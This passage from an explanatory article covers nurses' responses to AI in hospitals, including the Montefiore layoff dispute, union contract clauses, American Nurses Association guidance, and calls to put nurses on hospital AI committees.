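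This is mainly a dispute about jobs, and the nurses have not identified a patient the software harmed, but they also make a safety argument. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, said in Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026) that most cases are complex and "don't fit a template". She wants a licensed nurse to make the final review. Medicare's test of AI in Texas somewhat supports her request, because human review raised the approval rate, although the test concerns the insurer's side of the process.

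If Montefiore's argument succeeds, a hospital could avoid an AI clause by hiring a contractor and not asking how it does the work. Unions could prevent this by writing clauses that cover any software or contractor that takes over nurses' tasks, or that require the hospital to find out whether a vendor uses AI. The clauses on clinical judgment have had no such public test, so nobody yet knows how an arbitrator would rule if a hospital punished a nurse for ignoring an alert.

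### Nurses on AI committees

Professional associations mostly work through advice. In 2022, the American Nurses Association issued a position statement on the ethics of AI, and its journal has published a *Digital Defense Toolkit* on protecting people from harm caused by AI. This guidance reaches nurses who have no union, but hospitals can ignore it.

Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* that the National Academy of Medicine's 2025 code of conduct for AI calls for oversight teams that include "clinicians" but never specifically mentions nurses. They want every hospital's AI committee to include nursing leaders before it chooses a tool, and to track false alarms, overrides and near misses. They acknowledge that few studies have measured how much nurses' involvement improves a tool.

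Some hospitals have learned to consult nurses about their algorithms. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, staffed his team with doctors but no nurses until the chief nursing officer objected. He now advises, "if the doctor and nurse disagree, believe the nurse". At Mount Sinai in New York, a wound-care nurse proposed a bedsore-prediction tool and trains colleagues to use it. The hospital says the nurse's involvement is partly why so many of them do.

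A nursing leader on a committee may not have answered an alarm for years, so committees also need staff nurses. Cary and colleagues recommend giving nurse leaders access to each model's inputs and outputs and protected time to attend meetings. Staff nurses would need both even more, because a nurse with a full load of patients can't leave the ward for a meeting unless someone covers for her.
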